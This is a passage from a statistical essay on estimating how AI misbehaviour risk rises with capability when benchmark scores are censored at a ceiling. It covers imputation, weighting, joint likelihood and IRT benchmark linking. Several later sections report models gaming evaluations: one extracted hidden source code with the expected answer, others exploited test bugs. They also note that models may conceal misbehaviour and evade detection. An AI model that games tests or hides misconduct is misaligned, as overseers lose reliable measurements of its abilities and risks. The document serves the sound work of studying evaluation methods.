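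Logistic regression, the method closest to the AI case, did not prevent false positives. Brunner and Austin gave the control variable as much noise as signal and correlated its true value at 0.9 with a second variable that had no effect on the outcome. With 250 observations per data set, the test wrongly found an effect of the second variable in 957 of 1,000 data sets. Replacing the control variable with its ranks still produced 544 false positives in 1,000 linear regressions, so using leaderboard positions instead of scores does not solve the problem.

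The estimated effect can have the wrong sign. In another simulation with 500 observations, Brunner and Austin gave the second variable a negative effect. As that effect weakened from about −0.76 toward zero, a growing share of the tests gave a significant positive estimate.

In a regression with capability alone, noise and a ceiling push the slope in opposite directions. Noise spreads the recorded capabilities further apart without spreading the risks, which flattens the line. Rigobon and Stoker combine the two errors in one formula:

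fitted slope = b × (1 − δ) × (1 + Δ)

δ is the share of the variance in measured capability that is noise, before the cap applies, and Δ is the expansion from the cap. The estimated slope is too steep when Δ is larger than δ/(1 − δ) and too flat when it is smaller. In the eleven-model example, noise would cancel the 22% expansion if it made up about 18% of the variance. For a normal covariate capped equally at both ends, Rigobon and Stoker found that 30% noise offsets a cap on just under 40% of the data.

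The biases from noise and the ceiling would cancel only by luck, and that would correct only the slope. The models at the ceiling would still have the same recorded capability and the same risk estimate. The false generation effect would get larger, because noise and the ceiling both leave part of true capability uncontrolled for.

### Smooth compression and the logit of the score

Benchmark scores usually approach the ceiling gradually, along an S-shaped curve. If the eleven models take a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 0.8, the model with capability 4 scores 50%, the one at 7 scores 91.7% and the one at 10 scores 99.2%. No two scores are equal, but the top four are within eight percentage points of each other.

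The raw score behaves much like a capped one when used as the covariate. A straight line fitted to it estimates the best model's risk at 7.7%, when the true risk is 11.9%. The line predicts a risk of only 7.9% even for a perfect score, so the later model with a capability of 13 and a risk of 25% would again look fairly safe.

The logit of the score is linear in capability. On this benchmark, dividing the logit by 0.8 and adding 4 gives the true capability exactly if the score has no error. But the logit magnifies any error near the top, as the standard-error formula for high scores implies. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 0.18 capability units for the model with capability 4 and about 1.0 for the model with capability 10.

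How much this flattens the slope depends on which models are in the sample. Across all eleven, true capability varies so much that question-sampling noise lowers the slope by only about 2%. Among the three strongest, noise makes up about 45% of the variance, and the expected slope falls from 0.30 to about 0.17. A regression restricted to frontier models on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore miss a real effect of capability almost entirely, whereas the same benchmark works well for a sample that includes older and weaker models.

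The model at 10 has nearly a one-in-five chance of answering all 200 questions correctly, and the finite value that the analyst enters for a perfect score can raise or lower the estimated slope. In the hard-ceiling example, entering the three strongest models at 7 gave a slope of 0.37, but entering them at 12 gives 0.22. Atem and Matsouaka (2018), in *Linear regression model with a randomly censored predictor*, warn that replacing censored values with a fixed number often leads to severe bias.

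The logit also fails to straighten the curve when the benchmark's real ceiling is below 100%. With a ceiling of about 84%, as on SWE-bench Verified, the logit of the expected score never exceeds about 1.6, however capable the model is. This cap tends to make the estimated slope too steep again.

Whether the estimated slope is too steep or too flat depends on which problem is largest at the top of the scale. A hard limit on a precise benchmark steepens the slope, as does an unnoticed ceiling below 100%. Large random errors flatten it, as do high stand-in values for perfect scores or a second variable that closely tracks capability. The slope also flattens if scores are incomplete for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a tester stopping some runs early to save money. *Bias From Censored Regressors* (Stoker and Rigobon, 2009) finds that independent censoring of this kind biases ordinary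 least squares towards zero.

### When the risk measure is stuck at 0% or 100%

A ceiling or floor in the risk measure is a different problem, because chance partly determines which models reach the limit. Rigobon and Stoker point out that dropping capped observations biases the slope when the cap is on the outcome, but not when it is on the covariate. Suppose testers run the weakest of the eleven models 100 times. Its true rate of misbehaviour is 0.67%, so it has about a 51% chance of never misbehaving, which gives an observed rate of zero and a log-odds of minus infinity. If the analyst drops every such result, the remaining results for a model like this average 1.4%, twice the true rate. Weak models then look riskier than they are, which makes the estimated slope too flat.

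The remedy depends on why the outcome measure is at its limit. When the outcome is a count, such as no failures in 100 runs, a binomial model like logistic regression can use it directly. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, so a zero needs no stand-in value. When the scale can't register further differences, as when an AI model refuses every prompt in a test that is too easy, Tobit regression is the usual choice. It assumes that an unobserved outcome continues past the limit, and for an AI model at the limit it uses the probability that this outcome is at or beyond it. The econometrics chapter *Censoring and Selection* lists normally distributed, independent errors among the method's strong assumptions, and *Substantial Bias in the Tobit Estimator* (Wilson, Loughran and Brame, 2018) argues for alternatives. Neither approach corrects for a ceiling in the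 capability measure, and a study can have both problems at once if its strongest models are at the top of the benchmark and at 0% misbehaviour. According to *Distorted correlations among censored data* (Barchard and Russell, 2023), few methods can estimate even a simple correlation in that situation.

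## Estimating the effect when some scores are only lower bounds

A score at the ceiling sets a lower limit on a model's capability. Statisticians have several methods for using such limits in an explanatory variable. Most were developed for medicine, where the censored variable might be the age at which a patient's parent develops heart disease.

In many of the medical studies, the limit varies from person to person. One parent may leave the study at 50 and another at 80, so researchers see some high values and can estimate how the rest are distributed. But a benchmark has the same ceiling for every model, so its scores contain no information about how far above the ceiling the best models are. An analyst who wants to keep those models in the regression has to get that information elsewhere or assume it.

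### Dropping the capped models

The simplest method, called complete-case analysis, deletes the models above the ceiling and fits the regression to the rest. In the eleven-model example, where the true risk slope is 0.3 and the benchmark stops at 7, this removes the models at 8, 9 and 10. The other eight lie exactly on the true line, so the fitted slope is also 0.3.

Ashner and Garcia (2023), in *Exploring the Validity of the Complete Case Analysis for Regression Models*, work out when this estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as the sample grows. The condition is

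mean(u | X, Z, Δ) = 0

Here u is the scatter around the risk line, X is true capability, Z is any other covariates, and Δ records whether the model's score is capped. The condition requires that, at any given capability, capped and uncapped models both scatter evenly around the line. Other researchers have used four stronger conditions, such as a limit that is independent of everything else in the regression. Ashner and Garcia prove that each of these implies the weaker condition, so an analyst needs to assume only the weaker one.

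A fixed ceiling meets the condition if the regression line is correct, because whether a model is capped then depends only on its capability. The condition can fail when risk affects which models have usable scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of its measurements, lacks readings for several recent models. METR says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess autonomy-related risks, so whether a model has a reading may depend on how risky it looks. The condition can't be tested with the data because it involves the unobserved capabilities. Ashner and Garcia suggest drawing a diagram of the presumed causes and using it to judge whether the condition holds.

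In Ashner and Garcia's simulations of linear regression with 400 observations, three quarters of them censored, the average error in the slope stayed below 2% even when the condition failed, although the intercept was then off by 109%. The slope was barely affected because the simulation shifted all uncensored outcomes by the same amount. A shift that grew with capability would have biased the slope too. In logistic regression, the slope was off by as much as 24% with 400 observations and 16% with 1,200, which Ashner and Garcia attribute partly to the small number of cases left after deletion. Comparisons of AI misbehaviour include far fewer models than these simulations had observations, although each model contributes many test runs.

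Dropping also costs precision. With three quarters of the observations censored, the standard error of the slope in the linear simulations was two to five times what complete data gave. In the eleven-model example, suppose the models scatter around the line by 0.8 log-odds units. The standard error is 0.076 with all eleven models and 0.123 without the top three. Losing three models at random would typically raise it to only about 0.09. Removing the top three does more damage because it also shortens the range of capability that the line covers. (An analyst who can't tell that the model at exactly 7 belongs there would have to drop it as well, which doubles the original standard error.)

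The loss is greatest at the frontier. For a model with a capability of 10, the 95% interval for the risk on the fitted line runs from 5% to 25% with all eleven models, and from 2.5% to 42% without the top three. The second interval also assumes that the line stays straight beyond 7, which we can't check with the remaining models. Deletion was workable in Ashner and Garcia's own application, a study of apathy in Huntington disease, because 212 of 781 patients remained, but an analyst of AI risk who deletes cases loses the frontier models.

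To drop capped scores, the analyst has to recode them as missing first. Statistical packages usually delete missing values by default, but they treat a ceiling score as an ordinary number.

### Substituting a constant

An analyst can keep the capped models by entering a fixed number for them. Entering the ceiling gives the inflated slope of 0.367. Laboratory scientists sometimes multiply a measurement limit by √2 or by 2, which would put the three models at 9.9 or 14 and give slopes of 0.27 or 0.18. Such multiplication makes little sense on a scale without a natural zero. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling a ceiling of 150 would add 150 points, which is more than ten years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

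Another common choice is to substitute the average of the uncensored values. In the simulations by Atem and Matsouaka, this had exactly the same bias as dropping the censored cases, because points added at the mean of the explanatory variable don't change the slope of a least-squares line. In the eleven-model example, it would put the three most capable models at 3.5, in the middle of the other eight. The slope would be correct at 0.3, but the intercept would be too high, so the line would overstate the odds of misbehaviour by 57% at every capability level. Atem and Matsouaka cite a source that compares such substitutions to fabricating data.

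### Imputing capability above the ceiling

Conditional-mean imputation replaces each capped score with the average capability of all models above the ceiling. Lotspeich and Alt (2025), in *Improved Computational Efficiency and Stability When Imputing Censored Covariates*, give the formula

mean(X | X > c) = c + (∫ from c to ∞ of S(x) dx) / S(c)

S(x) is the share of models with a capability above x. The fraction is the mean excess, the average amount by which models above the ceiling exceed it. In the eleven-model example, the true mean excess is 2, so the formula puts all three capped models at 9 and the regression recovers the slope of 0.3. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution with the correct mean and spread would put them at 8.9, which is nearly as good.

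But the analyst doesn't know that distribution. Lotspeich and Alt derive formulas for several candidates, and these can give very different answers. For some log-logistic distributions, which have a heavy upper tail, the mean excess is infinite, so the method gives no value.

Many researchers avoid choosing a distribution by estimating S(x) with a Kaplan–Meier curve. They then compute the integral up to the largest observed value. Lotspeich and Alt warn that this biases the imputed values when the largest observation is censored. On a benchmark with a fixed ceiling, the largest observed value is the ceiling, so the integral is zero, the method returns c, and the estimated slope is again 0.367.

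Imputing a single value for each capped model also means treating a guess as a measurement, which makes the standard errors too small. Multiple imputation addresses this by drawing several plausible values for each capped model, fitting the regression to each completed data set and averaging the estimates. The standard error then includes the variation between the fits.

The draws have to take risk into account, because if risk rises with capability, the riskier of two capped models is probably the more capable one. Draws that ignore this remove the relationship between risk and capability above the ceiling, which flattens the slope. If such draws were exponential with the correct mean excess of 2, a large sample with the same mix of capabilities as the eleven models would give a slope of 0.27.

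Matsouaka and Atem (2020), in *Regression with a right-censored predictor, using inverse probability weighting methods*, defend using the outcome to fill in an explanatory variable. The practice may look circular, but they see it as a way to keep the imputation consistent with the regression that follows. The outcome adds little information about any one model, though. With a slope of 0.3 and scatter of 0.8, a model's misbehaviour locates its capability only to within about five units either way. The imputed values therefore depend mostly on the normal distribution assumed above, and would average 8.5 for the model at 8 and 9.0 for the model at 10.

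### Weighting the models below the ceiling

Inverse-probability weighting drops the censored cases and weights each remaining case by one divided by its probability of being uncensored, so cases that resemble the censored ones count for more. The method only works if every case has some chance of being uncensored, and a model above a fixed ceiling has no such chance.

Matsouaka and Atem calculate the weights in three ways. Kaplan–Meier weights use the probability that the limit lies above the observed value. A fixed ceiling lies above every uncapped value, so every weight is 1 and the result is the same as dropping the capped cases. Logistic weights come from a regression that predicts whether a case is censored from the outcome and other covariates. For a benchmark, this would use a weak model with unusually high risk to represent a strong one. Cox weights, which come from a standard method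 for modelling the time until an event, also use the value at which each case was censored.

When 40% of 400 observations were censored independently of the outcome, the slope was off by 36% with logistic weights, 14% when the censored observations were dropped, and 6% with Cox weights. When censoring depended on the outcome, the errors were 66%, 46% and 18%, in the same order. Cox weights did better because the censoring limit varied between cases. A benchmark's ceiling is the same for every model, so the advantage wouldn't carry over. Weighting is better suited to models that nobody has had time to test, because similar models have scores.

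### A joint model of risk and capability

Maximum likelihood doesn't need to pick a value for a capped model, because it averages over every capability above the ceiling. The analyst specifies p(y | x), the probability of the observed misbehaviour y at capability x, and f(x), the distribution of capability. If y is two failures in 100 runs, p(y | x) is a binomial probability with a failure rate given by logit(p) = a + bx. Each model then contributes one factor to the likelihood:

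uncapped model: p(y | x) × f(x)

capped model: ∫ from c to ∞ of p(y | x) f(x) dx

The integral weights each possible capability by how common it is under f and how well it explains the model's behaviour. The analyst multiplies the factors for all models and finds the values of a, b and the parameters of f that maximize the product. A Bayesian version adds prior distributions for these parameters and gives a range of plausible capabilities for each capped model.

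*SurvRegCensCov* (Hubeaux and Rufibach, 2014) provides software for the opposite problem, in which a blood marker that predicts survival can be too low for the laboratory to measure. In a simulated trial with 400 patients, the software estimated the marker's effect at 0.67 (standard error 0.06), compared with a true value of 0.70. The method assumed that the marker was normally distributed, as it was in the simulation.

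Atem and Matsouaka show what can happen when their maximum-likelihood method wrongly assumes a normal covariate. They simulated samples of 100 with a true slope of 0.5 and 40% of observations censored, and ran the method on both normal and strongly skewed covariates.

| Method | Bias, skewed covariate | Standard error | Bias, nearly normal covariate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No censoring | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
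| Dropping | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Single conditional-mean imputation | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Multiple imputation without the outcome | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| Multiple imputation with the outcome | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.46 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

Multiple imputation was about as imprecise as dropping the censored cases. Maximum likelihood was much more precise. On the skewed covariate, it overestimated the slope by 40% and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time, but its mean squared error was still lower than that of dropping the censored cases (0.31 against 0.75). An analyst with few models may reasonably accept some bias in exchange for precision. But the limits in these simulations varied between observations, so the data held some information about the upper tail, whereas with a fixed ceiling any estimate of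 f above c is an extrapolation.

### How much the tail assumption matters

The score assigned to the capped models depends on the assumed mean excess. In the example, a mean excess of 1, 2 or 5 gives all three capped models a score of 8, 9 or 12, respectively.

| Capped models placed at | Fitted slope | Estimated risk of the capped models | Predicted risk at capability 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.334 | 8.3% | 32% |
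| 9 | 0.300 | 9.1% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.216 | 10.3% | 12.5% |

The estimated risk of the capped models hardly changes with the assumed tail, because the regression fits their observed behaviour wherever they are placed on the capability scale. The forecast for a more capable model changes by a factor of 2.6. An analyst can therefore describe the average risk of today's capped models without knowing much about the tail, but can't forecast the risk of their successors without knowing more about it.

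The models below the ceiling don't determine which placement is right. With scatter of 0.8, their slope of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.123, so slopes of 0.216 and 0.334 are both within one standard error of 0.3. The analyst can report the slope for a range of placements and use outside information to narrow that range.

Release date is the easiest substitute to get for a capped capability score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier models' time horizons in METR's original plot at four months. An analyst could assume that a capped model released four months after the last measurable one has twice its horizon. But above the ceiling, the capability estimate would then depend only on release date, so the regression could no longer test whether newer models are riskier than their capability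 explains.

The pace of progress can also change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found that, since October 2025, the company's models had gained on its benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Extrapolating the earlier rate would capture only about half of the progress since then.

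Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, wouldn't have reflected this acceleration either. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause it. Estimating capped models' capability from compute assumes that a given increase in compute always produces the same increase in capability. If better training methods make a model more capable than its compute suggests, the resulting risk will appear in the regression as unexplained variation or as an effect of the developer. Outsiders can't fully check METR's findings on the acceleration because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

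Other capability tests are better evidence because they measure the capped model itself. They help only if they aren't capped too, and the analyst has to assume that the relation between the two tests among weaker models also holds above the ceiling. If the relation changes there, the estimated slope of risk on capability will be wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's time horizons with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that models can do. That objection concerns practical work more than test scores, but it matters if a risk model uses the horizon as a measure of what an AI could do outside a test.

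### METR's time horizon as a censored covariate

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It reported the model's result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, or about 2.7 doublings. If each doubling added 0.3 to the log-odds of misbehaviour, the predicted odds at the two ends would differ by a factor of 2.2.

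A hard cut-off at 16 hours would misrepresent this measurement because its interval starts well below 16 hours. A joint model can instead integrate over all possible capability values, weighting each by the probability it gives to the AI model's actual task results. The estimate then uses whatever information the long tasks provide and relies on the assumed capability distribution for the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because its estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

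| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. At 0.3 log-odds per doubling, the predicted odds of misbehaviour would differ by a factor of about four. The scoring rule also changes the order of the models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

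Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Apart from sampling error, the two estimates bracket the model's honest performance on those runs. Discarding the runs assumes that they would have gone like the others, and it left METR without data on several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable basis for a safety judgement, but an analyst who placed Sol on the trend on that basis couldn't then use Sol as evidence that the trend had continued.

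The problem may have been smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report (Smith), gives it a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed the estimate by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by more than 20 for Sol.

Even below the limit, equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models from their results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier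 than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If risk follows capability, it will rise less with each doubling of the horizon between 2 and 30 minutes than with each doubling above 30 minutes. A regression that drops the frontier models relies more on models in that 2-to-30-minute range, and could underestimate how fast risk rises among the most capable models.

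Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, it shifts all models equally on the logarithmic scale, which changes the intercept but not the slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

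*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. The longer tasks should let METR measure some models for which it previously had only a lower bound. The open-ended tasks test a different ability. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models are much better at coding than at this sort of task, so a single horizon that combined the two would be hard to interpret as a capability covariate.

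### When cheating affects both capability and risk

Cheating may also be an outcome in a risk regression. METR lists it among Sol's undesirable propensities, along with concealing misbehaviour. If an analyst regresses the rate of cheating on the time horizon, the same runs affect both variables.

Suppose two models are equally capable, but only one cheats. The scoring rule alone can then make cheating appear related to capability. If cheating runs count as failures, the cheater gets a shorter horizon, and less capable models appear to cheat more. If they count as successes, the cheater gets a longer horizon, and more capable models appear to cheat more.

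The size of this effect depends on how much the models differ in capability. Suppose that cheating is unrelated to true capability, and that the scoring rule lowers recorded capability by k units for each extra unit in the log-odds of cheating, Y. Recorded capability is then X − kY, and in a large sample

fitted slope = −k × Var(Y) / (Var(X) + k² × Var(Y))

If k = 1 and the log-odds have a scatter of 0.8, the slope would be −0.06 for models spread from 0 to 10, as in the eleven-model example, and −0.49 for models at only 8, 9 and 10. If the scoring rule rewarded cheating by the same amount, the slopes would be +0.06 and +0.49. The error is therefore small when the models span several generations, but it can dominate a comparison of frontier models.

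Leaving out models such as Sol because their readings are unreliable doesn't solve the problem. Whether a model stays in the sample then depends on how much it cheats, which violates Ashner and Garcia's condition. The remaining models would be better behaved than others of the same capability. If heavy cheating occurs mainly among the strongest models, dropping them would also make the estimated risk slope too flat.

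Undetected cheating biases recorded capability in the opposite direction from METR's standard rule. It raises the model's score and lowers its recorded rate of misbehaviour, so the model looks more capable and safer than it is. METR reviews runs with automated tools and human readers, but warns that future models may learn to evade detection. A falling rate of detected cheating among more capable models could therefore mean that they cheat less or that they hide it better.

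An analyst can reduce the mechanical link by measuring capability and misbehaviour on separate tasks, which keeps the two scores from sharing runs. A model that cheats on one set of tasks may also cheat on the other, so the capability tasks still need to be hard to exploit. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so different instructions could change a model's measured capability without changing its skill. Where no clean capability test exists, the analyst can fit the regression twice, counting cheating runs as failures the first time and as successes the second. If the slope changes sign, the data don't show whether risk rises or falls with capability.

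## Linking old and new benchmarks on one capability scale

When a model scores near the maximum on one benchmark, evaluators can test it on a harder one, but analysts cannot combine the new score with old ones in a risk regression until they know how the two tests compare. Linking puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale, so models measured only on the new test can enter the same regression as models measured only on the old one. Most linking methods come from educational testing, where each year's candidates take a different exam.

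### How exam boards link tests

Suppose last year's candidates averaged 70% on one exam and this year's averaged 65% on another. This year's candidates may be weaker, or their exam may be harder. Testers can tell which if the two exams share some questions, known as common items or anchors. If this year's candidates do as well on the anchors as last year's did, the new exam is harder. Alternatively, one group can take both exams. Any difference between its two scores comes from the exams, since the people are the same.

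To turn this overlap into a scale, testers use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that place candidates and questions on one scale using an S-shaped curve. Calibration means estimating the questions' difficulty and discrimination. In joint calibration, the tester fits one model to all the answers from both papers, and questions a candidate never saw contribute nothing to that candidate's estimate.

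A tester can also calibrate each paper separately. The same anchor question then gets two different sets of parameters because, as Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, explain, each calibration defines its own scale. A stretch u and a shift v convert one scale to the other:

- capability C becomes uC + v
- difficulty D becomes uD + v
- discrimination α becomes α/u

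The simplest way to find u and v is to give the anchors' difficulties the same average and spread on both scales. Very easy anchors can make this method inaccurate because their difficulties are hard to estimate. With a discrimination of 1, candidates at capability 0 get a question of difficulty −4 right 98.2% of the time and a question of difficulty −6 right 99.8% of the time. These rates are so close that the estimated difficulty of an easy anchor can be off by two units, which also shifts u and v.

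Stocking and Lord's method compares curves instead. It adds up the anchors' S-curves to get the number of anchors a candidate should get right at each level of capability, then picks the u and v that bring the two versions of this summed curve closest together. A badly estimated difficulty for an easy anchor then has little effect, because that anchor's curve is almost flat across the candidates' range of capability.

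In fixed-parameter calibration, the tester keeps the old questions' parameters at their established values and estimates parameters only for the new questions. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, applies this to AI by calibrating a base set of benchmarks jointly on reference models, then adding each new benchmark with all earlier parameters held fixed. This helps a risk regression because an old model's capability estimate doesn't change when a benchmark is added. But any error in the first calibration stays in the scale.

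Calibrating each period separately and linking the results both add error, and analysts often ignore the linking error. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) calibrates each period separately and represents the uncertainty with many draws of plausible parameter values. It then computes a new link for each draw, so the final intervals include the linking uncertainty. The method gives more weight to anchors with more responses and discards those whose estimates have not settled.

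### Models as bridges

New AI benchmarks rarely reuse old questions, so common items help mainly when developers revise an existing test. Most links therefore rely on bridging models, which have taken both the old and the new test. Models suit this role better than people do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that human examinees can rarely answer every question in a large collection, whereas every language model in its study answered all the questions.

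Published scores are much patchier than that, because developers and testers choose which benchmarks to run. Test conditions can also differ between benchmarks. If a bridging model had better tools or more computing time on the second test, the link will make that test look easier than it is. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) therefore treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting method, a resource budget and a grader, observed on a particular date.

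### Shift and stretch

The S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index also serves for linking:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and C, α and D are capability, discrimination and difficulty as before. Scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, and doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves each α(C − D) unchanged.

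The analyst has to fix the scale's zero point and unit by convention. They can give a chosen benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, or give two models fixed values. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses an IRT-inspired scale on which a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a given task. *BRIDGE* (2026) ties difficulty to the time people need for a task, which gives the numbers a practical meaning.

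The choice of capability scale changes the risk slope but not the predicted risks. If one analyst's unit equals 25 points on another analyst's scale, a slope of 0.05 per point becomes 1.25 per unit. Analysts can therefore compare risk slopes from different studies only after converting them to the same capability scale.

### A link worked by hand

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a discrimination of 1. A has a difficulty of 0, and B's difficulty is unknown. Three models have scores on both.

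| Score on A | Log-odds on A | Score on B | Log-odds on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 2 | 4.7% | −3 | 5 |
| 95.3% | 3 | 11.9% | −2 | 5 |
| 98.2% | 4 | 26.9% | −1 | 5 |

Because A has a difficulty of 0, the models' log-odds on A equal their capabilities, which are 2, 3 and 4. Each model's log-odds are five lower on B, so B has a difficulty of 5. A stronger model that scores 73.1% on B has log-odds of 1 on it, so its capability is 6. It would have scored 99.8% on A, and at that score a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the capability estimate a lot.

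The scores in the table fit the curves exactly, but real scores contain error. If each benchmark has 200 independent questions, the estimate of B's difficulty from the three models has a standard error of about 0.25, so its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 5.5.

Now suppose that only stronger models, with capabilities of 5, 6 and 7, have taken both tests. They score between 50% and 88% on B, which measures them well. On A, they score between 99.3% and 99.9%.

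| Capabilities of the bridging models | Expected wrong answers on A, out of 600 | Standard error of B's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 37 | 0.25 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 2 | about 0.7 |

The link now depends entirely on about two wrong answers on A. There is a 13% chance that none of the three models makes a mistake on A, in which case the data give only a lower limit for B's difficulty. If that happens and B's scores come out as expected, entering 99.9% for each perfect score would place B at about 5.9, while entering 99.99% would place it at about 8.2. The error would carry over to every later model measured only on B.

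The best bridging models lie midway between the two benchmarks' difficulties, and the link gets less precise as those difficulties move apart. With 200 questions on each test, one model at the midpoint gives an estimate of B's difficulty with a standard error of 0.23 if the benchmarks are two units apart, 0.38 if they are five apart and 0.75 if they are eight apart. At eight units, it takes about eleven such models to match the precision of one model at two units. Testers should therefore start using a successor well before the old benchmark saturates.

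### When the new benchmark has an unknown slope

The hand-worked link is easier than a real one because both benchmarks' discriminations are known. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini's scores as 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. The difference is 2.7 in log-odds. We can't tell from one bridging model how much harder FrontierMath is, because the answer depends on the discriminations. It would be 13 index points harder if both benchmarks had the discrimination of ARC-AGI (0.21), and 34 points harder if both had that of WeirdML (0.08).

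Several bridging models of different strength can, because they show how fast the new score rises with the old one. Costa fits the line

g(new score) = intercept + β × g(old score)

where g is a transformation such as the log-odds. If β is 1, the new benchmark only shifts the scale, and any other value means that it also stretches it. For the six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa estimates β at 0.98 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16.

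The interval for β is wide enough to allow a sizeable error, even though this looks like a pure shift. A new model that scores five log-odds units above the bridging models' average on the new test would be 6.3 units above their average on the old scale if β is 0.79, but 4.3 units above it if β is 1.16. With a risk slope of 0.3 per unit, the predicted odds of misbehaviour differ by a factor of 1.8 between these two values of β.

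The estimated stretch also depends on how the scores are transformed. For the same six models, β is 1.31 on raw scores, which suggests that MMLU-Pro stretches the scale by about a third, and 1.98 on the logarithm of the scores. On the log-odds scale, there is hardly any stretch. Log-odds are the natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, though Costa notes that this doesn't make them uniquely correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions from MMLU, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so it may measure a somewhat different ability.

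Costa calculates that links with six or seven models have an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the stretch is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 bridging models with the same spread of scores. Testers could use fewer if they chose models from across the old benchmark's range, since widely spaced points determine a slope more precisely. Using only frontier models is the worst choice because their old scores are bunched near the ceiling.

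### Stitching 38 benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the S-curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Two models can still be compared if a chain of shared benchmarks and models connects them. To strengthen these chains, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

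They estimated all capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together by least squares, with a small penalty on large parameter values (regularisation) to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, the first GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65.

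When the S-curve is fitted by least squares, its flattening near a ceiling helps the analyst. An error of one percentage point counts the same at 50% as at 99%, but capability barely affects the predicted score at 99%. A strong model's estimated capability therefore depends almost entirely on its scores on harder benchmarks. If it has no such scores, the penalty determines how far above the ceiling the model is placed.

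Ho and colleagues checked the result against METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures and predicted the rest, with an R² of 0.85. GPQA alone gave 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This supports using the composite as a capability covariate, but a high R² is easier to get when models come from several years, because almost any two measures of progress rise together over time. The result is weaker evidence that the index orders the newest models correctly.

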